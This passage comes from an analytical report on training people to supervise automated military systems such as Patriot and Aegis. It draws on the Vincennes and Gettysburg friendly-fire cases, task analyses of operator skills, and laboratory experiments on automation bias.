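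The Army's personnel system was another obstacle. Research cited in the *Armed Forces Journal* article suggests that operators of such systems need several years of full-time work to reach an intermediate level of skill, but the Army routinely moved them to other posts sooner. A better course would therefore lose much of its value if its graduates soon changed jobs.

Hawley also came to doubt how much training could achieve. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still supported automatic operation against a mass missile attack, in which operators who distrusted the software and intervened too often could be overwhelmed.

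### The Vincennes and the opposite error

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, the Navy's automated air defence system. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft, as an attacker might descend.

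The crew was under extreme stress. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. The crew therefore had reasons to expect an attack, and they seem to have interpreted what they saw as one.

The error counts as under-reliance, which describes what the crew did but does not show that they distrusted Aegis. Kahn and colleagues say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, so they may have trusted the system fully but misread the information or never looked at it properly. Teaching operators to trust Aegis more would help those who reject its data but not those who misread the altitude, who would need to practise reading the display aloud and correcting each other under pressure.

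A lesson drawn only from Patriot could even have made this accident more likely. If instructors mainly teach that the software may be wrong, a crew that already expects an attack has one more reason to dismiss a reading that contradicts that expectation. Hawley's 2007 report nonetheless lists the Vincennes among the precedents that Patriot's human-factors specialists should have studied. Hawley found no mention of the incident in two decades of their documents.

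### Does organisation explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that the Army and Navy built different biases into how they use similar machines. The Navy's Aegis offers much the same choice of manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation as the Army's Patriot. If the technology is this similar, the difference in how crews use it must come largely from doctrine, staffing and training.

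The evidence about the Army is fairly strong. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and the investigators' descriptions of drills and unquestioning trust match that guidance. In the Navy, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identification friend or foe (IFF), the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, might be malfunctioning, and it placed responsibility firmly on the people at the consoles.

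This supports the claim that the two services used similar tools differently, but it is weaker support for the claim that the difference explains the accidents. The services had different jobs. The guidance that Kahn and colleagues quote gives the short time available against ballistic missiles, Patriot's main targets in Iraq, as the reason for fast, automatic engagement. The Navy might have chosen the same default if it had faced mainly those targets. A Patriot crew also had less information than a cruiser's crew. The Defense Science Board found communications so poor that a battery could be "very much alone," whereas a cruiser has a room of people who can compare reports.

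The evidence about Navy training is also thin. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so we cannot infer from it what that crew had learned. It warned that the equipment may be at fault when a contact does not answer the IFF query, and it told sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Operators who follow that instruction treat a missing reply as grounds to fire, despite the warning.

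The Army later tried part of the Navy's arrangement. It no longer considered two people in a van sufficient, so it gave Patriot battalions a coordination centre modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. In the 2006 test of this arrangement and a new software build, mistaken engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent. The crews had not met their training goals before the test, so it could not separate weaknesses in the arrangement from weaknesses in their preparation. The result still suggests that copying the Navy's staffing would not be enough.

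### The Gettysburg in 2024

The Navy's next well-documented accident after the Vincennes shootdown resembles that case no more than it resembles Patriot, which is some evidence against the idea that the Navy's organisation biases crews against their machines.

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane length or two behind a second jet. The Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier's strike group and, according to American Homefront Project (2025), had the latest version of Aegis. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the group that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile.

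Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the investigators' 152-page report, which traced the error back through the whole evening. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded to American air strikes sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the group. The cruiser's captain was surprised enough by this to call superiors. Later, observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew had marked the two Super Hornets as "unknown."

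The IFF system had also been failing intermittently. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that several crew members knew of frequent faults, but those on duty at the time did not know the system was down. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over as the jets were returning. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

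*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators found people up and down the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of information from the Gettysburg's technology, although the Navy supposedly teaches the opposite. The Army made the same error in 2003, when Patriot crews accepted a label that the software had produced. The Gettysburg's crew seem to have been misled partly by the absence of a label, because they thought friendly jets would show up as friendly.

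How strongly a missing reply suggests a missile depends on whether the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment works. Suppose a working IFF system gets an answer from 98 percent of friendly jets and never from a missile. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault loses half of the jets' answers, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. The screen looks the same in both cases, but in the second the silence is very weak evidence for firing.

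Navy manuals had taught since at least 1991 that IFF can fail, but the new watch also needed to know that it was failing that night. Although a classroom course cannot supply that fact, it can train crews to report faults when they hand over the watch, and to ask about the state of the identification equipment before they treat the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy.

The Navy emphasises a different training failure. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. An official from the group told investigators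 that their joint practice at sea had lasted two days, with no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

Joint practice might have helped with several of that night's problems, such as the confusion over which aircraft were still flying. It might also have sped up the response once the shooting started. After a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire. But the ship fired its second missile within about a minute of the first, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch.

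Investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain most heavily, and the Navy replaced him, but others shared the responsibility. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had misjudged the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) quotes Bradley Martin, a RAND researcher and retired Navy captain, who saw the Truman group's several accidents as signs that the Navy was unready for extended combat. A tired crew can make these mistakes even after good training.

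The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The IFF problem also affected other surface ships. Because the Navy is repairing the software and retraining crews at the same time, a fall in mistaken identifications would not show which had worked. No later public inquiry appears to have examined how much Aegis crews trust the system, or whether their training gives them an accurate understanding of its faults.

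### Few cases and no comparison group

Even a perfect record in the next war would be weak evidence that Patriot training had improved. If each engagement still had a 2 in 11 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, 11 engagements would pass without such a mistake about 11 percent of the time. Real engagements are also not independent, since the same radar fault or crowded airspace can affect several of them.

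Investigators also rarely study crews who had the same training but did not fail. The Gettysburg case allows a rough comparison. More than 30 American surface warships had fought in the region, and the IFF fault was widespread, yet the Gettysburg appears to be the only one that shot down a friendly jet. The fault alone was evidently not enough to cause the shootdown. The ship's short time with its strike group, its captain's decisions or bad luck could have made the difference. To separate these, the Navy would have to compare the training and experience of the other crews, including any who nearly fired but stopped.

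Knowing the outcome makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. After the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and so recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this a clear case of hindsight bias. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information" available. They assembled that information over months, whereas the captain had low situational awareness and a team that could not restore it.

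Hawley can partly answer the charge that his diagnosis is hindsight, because he wrote a paper in 1992 warning of what could happen if the Army relied on Patriot's automatic mode. A senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Hawley says specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very poor at predicting how many or when. His early warning makes his diagnosis more credible, but it provides no estimate of how many errors a better training course would prevent.

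The published evidence on Patriot also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems. Hawley wrote or co-wrote much of it, and Kahn and colleagues draw on the same research for their account of the Army. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions separately, but its full report and those of the boards of inquiry are classified. The Navy removed many of the investigators' conclusions from the public version of the Gettysburg report.

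Better training could not have supplied information that the equipment failed to provide. The Defense Science Board found that the systems meant to identify coalition aircraft as friendly "performed very poorly" in 2003, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed them after the same problem appeared in exercises. A Patriot crew that doubted the Tornado's label would have had less than ten seconds to find other evidence, and poor communications with anyone who might have had it. Earlier decisions, which were largely up to commanders, offered a better chance of preventing the shootdown: whether to run Patriot automatically when the enemy was launching few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying, whether to give batteries the flight schedules, and whether to set safe corridors for returning jets.

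## Which skills the job requires

Training developers usually start with a task analysis, in which they list what a job demands and compare it with what recruits can already do. The course then has to teach what recruits can't yet do. Accident investigators instead work back from a failure to what the crew did not know.

### From a mission to a lesson

The US Army calls this stage front-end analysis because it comes before course design. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual procedure, in which analysts divide a mission into jobs, jobs into tasks and tasks into steps. They turn the tasks into learning objectives and choose a teaching method for each according to its difficulty. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) adds that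 analysts stop dividing when they reach skills the trainees already have.

Suppose the mission is to defend an airfield. One job is tactical control officer, and one of that officer's tasks is to identify a track. The steps might be to read the track's speed and altitude, look for a reply to the identification query, compare the track with the list of expected flights, and report. An instructor can teach and time each step.

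This works well for setting up a radar, where the steps come in a fixed order. But when an operator identifies aircraft, the next step depends on what the last one revealed, and several routes can lead to the same correct answer. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could meet every task standard in turn and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. Cobb and colleagues also note that the procedure shows which tasks people must coordinate but not how they do it. In the airfield example, no step prompts the officer to tell the next watch that the identification equipment has been failing.

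### The front-end analysis for Patriot

*Alternative Front End Analysis for Automated Complex Systems* (Drzymala, Buehner and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers from the Army Research Institute, which studies soldiers' behaviour and training, worked with contractors to add two analyses to the standard one. It reports what they found when they tried the expanded analysis on Patriot air battle management, the work of identifying tracks and controlling engagements.

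For the team analysis, the researchers examined the crew as a whole, including how crews detect errors and whether another member steps in to question what is happening. For the expertise analysis, they asked operators who had deployed to describe an unpredictable event, how they noticed it and what they had to know to resolve it. Less experienced operators were also useful because they could describe what they were struggling to learn.

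The courses seemed to offer no formal training in key team skills, which crews picked up incidentally through repeated exercises. Operators could also pass certification without understanding the reasons for their actions, because evaluators scored performance and did not consistently test understanding. The soldiers were not surprised by either finding.

Drzymala and colleagues conclude that the standard method could not capture these needs. They doubt that the Army had merely applied the method badly, because the Army had refined the course for years. But according to Hawley and colleagues, the Defense Science Board complained in 2003 that the Army rarely performs job and task analysis properly. If poor execution was the cause, the Army could also misapply a more demanding method.

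The researchers also tried their approach on the networked air defence system that the Army was then developing. Nobody had yet used it in operations, so they had no experts to interview and relied on draft documents and their findings from Patriot. Any new AI system poses this problem at first, and frequent updates would bring it back. According to a review cited by Cobb and colleagues, Patriot's training failures arose partly because the Army did not repeat the analysis after major upgrades.

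### What Patriot soldiers considered most dangerous

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators. They asked each soldier to rank eight common problems from earlier research by how much they could harm the mission, with 8 as the worst.

An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average score of 6.9. Failure to combine critical information into a picture of the situation ranked second (5.6), and a poor grasp of one's own role in the battle ranked third (5.1). Automation bias ranked second to last, at 3.0.

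Most of the soldiers attributed that low rank to their training. They said they would not simply give in to the system when deciding whether to fire, because their instructors had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily. The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists in air defence, were more worried about automation bias than the others. Perhaps people have to know the system well before they can see where they might over-rely on it, but the groups were too small for a statistical comparison.

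The ranking is less puzzling if, as the researchers think, automation bias often results from the problem that the soldiers ranked first. An operator who does not know that a certain maintenance fault degrades identification has no reason to question a label while that fault is present. If the researchers are right, explaining the fault should help more than another warning against blind trust.

From the literature and the interviews, the researchers settled on six key skills. These are system operation, interpretation of data, decision-making, vigilance, situational awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) and crew resource management (making good use of everyone and everything available to the crew). They proposed seven changes to training:

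- standard measures of these skills, to supplement outcomes such as whether the crew destroyed the missile
- teaching why the system behaves as it does, and what its limits are
- giving trainees an early mental model of how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together
- scenario discussions away from the console, where crews trace the later consequences of an action
- instruction in crew resource management before crews start exercises
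- crew training on which data and messages build a shared picture, and where they come from
- practice in one another's jobs before deployment

It would be hard to judge the other six without the first, because a crew that accepts every label will score perfectly in an exercise where every label is correct.

### Working with uncrewed vehicles

In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (2020), Anania, Atkinson and colleagues at a Navy training research centre reviewed the literature and accident history to identify the knowledge, skills and attitudes people need to work alongside uncrewed vehicles. They grouped these under communication, trust and workload.

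Much of their list resembles the Patriot list, including knowledge of the system, coordination and awareness of the situation, but theirs gives more attention to workload. A pilot with several drones has to hand tasks to the automation when busy and take them back later, while keeping track of how the tasks are divided. Communication also changes, because a drone may not share the crew's understanding of the mission the way a human wingman would.

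They want operators to calibrate their trust, but also to have a general propensity to trust automation, and they cite a Defense Science Board recommendation for training that builds trust. These aims can conflict. More trust helps only operators who now trust the system too little, so a course that raised everyone's trust would make over-reliance worse among the rest.

### Seven skills and what mastery looks like

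These analyses divide the work differently, but seven skills cover most of what they call for.

An operator has to know the system's limits and the conditions that degrade its performance. Hawley and colleagues, following Lee and See, want training to cover how reliable the system should be, why it fails, and how the situation affects it. A skilled operator can say at the start of a shift which of the day's conditions will make the output worse and which errors to expect. Knowing that a classifier is "90 percent accurate" is not enough for this. Because someone must first find the weak spots, Hawley and colleagues call for tests that push the system past the point where it works. They are not sure that even well-prepared operators can judge each situation correctly.

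Monitoring means checking the right things often enough, and keeping this up for hours. Good operators notice a changed mode or a missing data feed before an alarm sounds. They also notice when they have spent too long on one puzzling track. According to the 2019 study, courses struggle to teach this because trainees seldom monitor for long periods, whereas Patriot crews on deployment work for 12 to 24 hours at a time.

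Operators who cross-check the software's label need to know which sources are independent of it. A second screen that repeats the label adds no evidence, and neither does a colleague who has just read it aloud, but a report from a different sensor may add a great deal.

Operators deciding when to override a system have to estimate whether they or the system is more likely to be right, how much harm each mistake would do and how much time remains. A good operator also leaves correct output alone. A proposal in Small Wars Journal would have military teachers question an AI's suggested grades hundreds of times before anyone expects a commander to question its targets under fire. The repetition is sensible, but marking essays offers little practice with deadlines or enemy deception.

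An operator who takes over by hand must pick up a task halfway through, possibly while the screen shows the situation incorrectly. Patriot soldiers expect to do a crewmate's job at times as well as their own. Operators must also hand control back correctly. The 2019 study mentions some who adjust a setting and then fail to return to the correct mode.

Operators communicate with the machine by entering settings whose effects they can predict and by knowing where it displays its mode and planned actions. They tell the crew what they see, how sure they are and what they have not checked. Cobb and colleagues observed that this seemed to work best in crews that stayed together and developed common terms.

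A useful fault report records the conditions, the software version, the output and what turned out to be true, so that someone else can reproduce the error. It also has to reach the people on watch. On the Gettysburg, they did not know that the identification equipment was down.

This list of skills rests on literature reviews and practitioners' judgement. None of the three analyses tested whether operators who were better at a skill such as interpretation made fewer mistaken engagements. The Patriot studies also draw heavily on Hawley's work, so their agreement with him is weaker confirmation than it looks. Cobb and colleagues caution that experts can be overconfident and are often poor at predicting how novices will perform. The list is a reasonable starting point for a course, but later experiments could show that some of the skills matter little or are hard to teach.

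### What one alert is worth

Operators need several of these skills at once when software flags a target. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are hostile. It flags 95 percent of the hostile vehicles and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not hostile | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

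Only 19 of the 68 flagged vehicles (28 percent) are hostile. Yet the classifier's supplier can truthfully call it 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. Software that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly, an accuracy of 98 percent.

An untrained operator who has heard the 95 percent figure may treat each flag as nearly certain. Published rules of thumb could instead lead the operator to rely on the classifier too little. Hawley and colleagues cite research that found automation less than 75 percent reliable to be worse than none, and Anania and colleagues put the threshold at about 70 percent. A trainee who compared the 28 percent figure with those thresholds would wrongly switch the classifier off.

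A trained operator treats the flag as a reason to look more closely. It raises the chance that the vehicle is hostile from 2 to 28 percent, which may justify sending a drone but does not establish that the vehicle is a target. The classifier still saves a lot of time, because checking the 68 flagged vehicles at three minutes each takes about 3.4 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000.

The operator then looks for an independent source. Suppose a second sensor confirms 90 percent of the hostile vehicles it examines and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the others, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. On average, it will confirm about 17 of the 19 hostile vehicles and about 5 of the 49 others. A vehicle that passes both checks is hostile with a probability of 78 percent. Confirmation by a third independent source of the same quality would raise that to 97 percent. If the second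 source merely repeats the classifier's answer, the probability stays at 28 percent.

Requiring more confirmations also means missing more real targets. The classifier alone misses one of the 20 hostile vehicles. Requiring one confirmation raises the average number missed to about three, and requiring two raises it to between four and five. How many to require is a commander's decision because it depends on the harm from each kind of mistake.

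The hostile vehicle that the classifier missed is among 932 others. An operator who checked 50 of them at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding it. It makes more sense to look where the classifier is known to do badly, such as under trees, or where troops have reported something.

In an enemy column where half the vehicles are hostile, the same classifier's flags would be right 95 percent of the time. The operator may therefore need intelligence staff to estimate the proportion of local vehicles that are hostile, and to update the estimate when the unit moves.

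### Console operators, commanders and maintainers

The Patriot studies concentrate on crews, trainers and evaluators. For commanders and maintainers, the following table partly extends their findings by inference.

| Skill | Console operator | Commander | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing limits | Recognises conditions that degrade the output | Knows where nobody has tested the system, and chooses modes accordingly | Knows which faults degrade which functions |
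| Monitoring | Watches tracks, alerts and modes | Watches workload and how often staff reject the output | Watches error logs and trends in performance |
| Cross-checking | Compares a label with an independent sensor or report | Asks what evidence besides the software supports a target | Compares a diagnosis with a direct measurement |
| Overriding | Rejects a label or halts an engagement | Refuses a request, and sets out who may override and when | Withdraws equipment that has passed its automatic test but works badly |
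| Taking over | Identifies tracks or steers a vehicle by hand | Plans without the software's recommendation | Finds a fault without diagnostic software |
| Communicating | Voices doubts early | Invites objections and says what would change the decision | Tells crews what a repair or update has changed |
| Reporting faults | Records the conditions and the output | Makes sure that reports reach someone who can act | Reproduces the fault and warns other units |

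A commander has to know what the staff's software assumes, but does not need to operate the console as well as the crew does. If the commander in the vehicle example believes that a flag is 95 percent certain, the request for fire will look far stronger than it is. Commanders also decide how much time their staff have for checking, which can matter more than how skilled the staff are at it.

Maintainers can rely too much on software too. Anania and colleagues define trust in automation as calibrated trust in diagnostic software, and they list troubleshooting as a separate skill. If the diagnostic software identifies the wrong part as faulty, and a maintainer replaces that part without testing the repair, the crew will believe that their identification equipment works and will give too much weight to an aircraft's failure to reply.

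### Which manual skills to keep

Operators lose practice at whatever the machine does for them. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's warning that software that filters information can also hide the cues experts use, keep novices from learning those cues, and teach both groups to wait passively for an answer. Yet the operator may have to take over in a situation the machine could not handle. Hawley and colleagues therefore ask whether trainees should first learn on less automated equipment, but they leave the question to future research.

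There is little evidence on how often manual skills need practice. Cobb and colleagues report that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, predicted that Patriot operators' performance would fall quickly once they stopped practising. The institute used a model that estimates how well people retain a task based on the task's features. It did not measure how much Patriot crews forgot, and Cobb and colleagues do not say how often crews should practise.

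A unit could work out how often its operators need to practice by testing them. Suppose that each month without practice, a tenth of the operators who can still identify tracks by hand lose the ability. After two months, 81 percent of the original group can still do it, and after three months, 73 percent can. A commander who wants at least 80 percent ready would schedule practice every two months. If a fifth lost the skill each month, practice would have to be monthly. Repeating one familiar drill might not be enough, because the researchers Cobb and colleagues cite think practice has to include new and harder scenarios.

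In 2006, Hawley and colleagues reported that Israel's Patriot operators took periodic hands-on examinations and that anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. An Israeli tactical control officer also needed at least 31 months of courses and unit experience to qualify, while an American one could qualify in as little as eight. American air traffic controllers, whose work is similar, took 28 to 40 months. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either comparison shows how long training should last, and they do not compare error rates.

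Generative AI has extended the debate about skills from operating consoles to staff work. SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, a study of 131 officer specialties by an American policy organisation, estimates that existing tools could heavily affect up to 64 percent of the daily workload in some specialties. Because checking AI output is also work, this figure is not the share of work that officers could stop doing.

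In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) argues that the Army needs a "competence line". Leaders would sort tasks into those that machines should do, those that soldiers and machines should share, and those that soldiers must be able to do unaided. Commanders would then train and assess their soldiers accordingly. Reid wants soldiers to still be able to fight when the systems are wrong, unavailable or insufficient.

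Cognitive offloading, as Augier and Porchia call it in *AI in Military Education*, is one way to lose skills. Students who hand the mental effort of an assignment to AI may produce good work but learn little from it. They then lack the knowledge to spot the AI's mistakes. In *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force*, Stenson gives an example from the Army's doctrine writers, in which an AI based a test question on an outdated manual. The error was caught only because the user was an expert on the subject.

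Others want the Army to focus on newer skills. Modern War Institute's *Building the Army's Human Advantage* argues that a soldier's ability to fly a drone no longer limits what a unit can achieve. As software takes over navigation and target recognition, soldiers need to supervise several systems, validate recommendations and fit drones into a larger battle. Army officials made a related point in October 2026 when they called for training in "new basics" (Stassis, 2026, *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*). Training time is limited, so time spent flying by hand leaves less for practising supervision.

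This is a good argument for cutting some manual practice, but it does not apply equally to every skill. A manual skill can be useful as a fallback or as a way to judge the machine's output. Flying a radio-controlled drone by hand is no fallback if jamming has cut the link, and a crew cannot calculate a ballistic missile interception by hand in the seconds available. The crew still has to know what a real missile track looks like, because that knowledge may be its only protection against a false one. For an imagery analyst, the ability to recognise a launcher unaided serves both purposes, so it should be among the last skills to lose practice time.

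A commander can test a decision to stop practising a skill before making it permanent. If the staff switch off the software during an exercise and still finish the task in time, they have kept the skill. If they cannot, the commander has to decide whether to resume practice or accept that the unit will stop doing that task whenever the system fails.

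## Laboratory tests of training against over-reliance

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." If they are right, armed forces should spend their money on better equipment or larger crews instead of training against it. But Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that training military personnel against automation bias "could be effective." He was commenting on *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so experiments that give similar people different training are a better test.

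A course that halved the number of mistakes would not have "prevented" them, but it would still be worth running. Manzey also co-wrote reports of several experiments in which people who had seen a system fail checked it more carefully afterwards. The useful questions are therefore how much training helps, against which errors and for how long.

### Explaining automation bias to operators

Much of the early research came from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who worked with NASA in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, they studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. In another NASA experiment, described in an essay for the Modern War Institute, some crews used electronic checklists with automated decision cues. When the cues were wrong,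 these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and they talked less before deciding.

Experiments like these show that trained professionals are prone to automation bias, but they don't test what a lesson about the bias would achieve. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a direct test with students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when a gauge or the map required them to press a button. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong or miss an event, but that the gauges and map were always right.

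Skitka's team first compared 40 students who used the aid with 40 who worked without it. The aid gave no alert on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. But students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would therefore have prevented most of the omission errors but made overall performance worse.

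These students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. A lesson that corrected their estimate would have raised their trust. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds, but this is a correlation, so the feeling may not have caused the errors.

The next experiment tested remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. The researchers gave them one of three kinds of instruction and then counted how many of six wrong directives they followed.

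| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids and make omission and commission errors, so they must check every directive | 2.59 |

Only the students who learned about the two errors did significantly better than the others. They followed a third fewer wrong directives than the students with ordinary instruction, but they still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives even though the correct information was on the same screen. *Complacency and bias* is therefore right that training did not prevent the bias, though a short explanation reduced it.

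The explanation had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports the same pattern. A likely reason is that a directive on the screen reminds a trained person to check it, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid misses. To catch such an event, the students had to keep scanning the gauges while their hands and eyes were busy with the target.

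Working in pairs did not help either. The co-pilots were supposed to help monitor the aid, but they also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, a reasonable imitation of a crew in which everyone has another job. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias also persisted in two-person crews of real pilots, but it did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

One weakness of the student experiment is that wariness had almost no downside. The gauges were always right and took moments to check, so a student who distrusted every directive could score perfectly. Operators with less dependable evidence may respond to the same lesson by rejecting good advice. Suppose software gives 94 correct directives and six wrong ones. If training prevents 1.25 mistaken acceptances, as it did in the experiment, but also leads the operator to reject two correct directives, the operator will make more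 mistakes than before.

### Letting trainees experience failures

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people learn more from a failure than from a warning. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which ran automatically until a valve leaked or a sensor broke. A software aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. To check the aid, participants had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which showed its readings for only ten seconds, so the researchers could record exactly what each person had checked. Participants also had two side tasks to keep them busy.

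In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's (2008) study using this task, some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others only learned that failures might occur. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not check the system more often when the aid reported no fault, and such checks are the only way to catch a fault the aid has missed.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then ran the reverse of that experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. Everyone practised manual fault-finding in one four-hour session and learned to use the aid in another. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during practice. The researchers asked the students to write down every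 fault and told them afterwards how many they had detected. This feedback matters because a trainee who never learns of a missed alarm may think the aid worked perfectly.

The students then worked for 100 minutes and encountered 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80 percent failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms.

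When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well: 22 percent of the warned students and 18 percent of the others failed to notice. The warned students had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others learned in practice. If these percentages held in a unit of 20 operators, about 16 would miss their first silent failure without the practice and about four would miss it with the practice. About four would miss the next one either way.

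For a military crew, that first failure may kill someone. Crew members also change jobs often, so a failure the unit has seen before may be new to the current operator. Because the warned students had heard that the aid could fail, a briefing about other crews' experiences may be a poor substitute for practice.

The protection was also narrow. In the minutes before each fault, students who had experienced missed alarms looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the warned students. But once the aid had diagnosed a fault, both groups checked only about 60 percent of the readings that mattered. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups.

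That last comparison is confounded because by then the warned students had also experienced two missed alarms. The readings students checked during the first nine faults are better evidence, since the aid had not yet failed in the test. They also show no difference between the groups, but with so few students, only a large difference would have been detectable.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that exposure to failures protects people mainly against the kinds they have experienced, and that a course should therefore include failures of every main function. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues similarly study wrong advice, which they link to automation bias, separately from missing advice, which they link to complacency.

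An imagery course would need at least one set of exercises in which the software labels a fuel truck as a launcher and another in which it leaves a launcher unlabelled. Analysts who had practised only on wrong labels might become good at questioning the labels on an image but be no more likely to search the rest of it.

Exposing trainees to failures also has drawbacks. The students who had experienced missed alarms looked up about a third more readings, and the aid had failed far more often in their practice than most fielded systems would. If trainees assume that real systems fail as often as the one in the course, they may check too much and act too slowly. An instructor could tell them to expect fewer failures in service than in the course, but these experiments did not test whether that would help.

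### A first failure and a second

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a larger sample to test how one wrong diagnosis affects the response to a later one. They trained 88 engineering students over two days and admitted only those who had passed a test of manual fault-finding. The students then worked with the aid until it gave a critical wrong diagnosis. Half had already seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the critical one. The table shows how many students in each group of 22 followed the critical wrong diagnosis.

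| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5, over half an hour | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20, over two hours | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20 percent) | 2 of 44 (5 percent) |

Experiencing an earlier failure cut commission errors by about three quarters across all 88 students. This is the best evidence from Berlin that such experience can reduce these errors and not just increase checking.

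Most of the difference, however, came from the half-hour sessions. After two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one student. The protection may have faded as the aid kept working, or the numbers may be too small to show it. The students' checking behavior gives some support to the second explanation. In the two-hour sessions, those who had seen an early failure checked 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others, and the gap lasted throughout. They did not take measurably longer.

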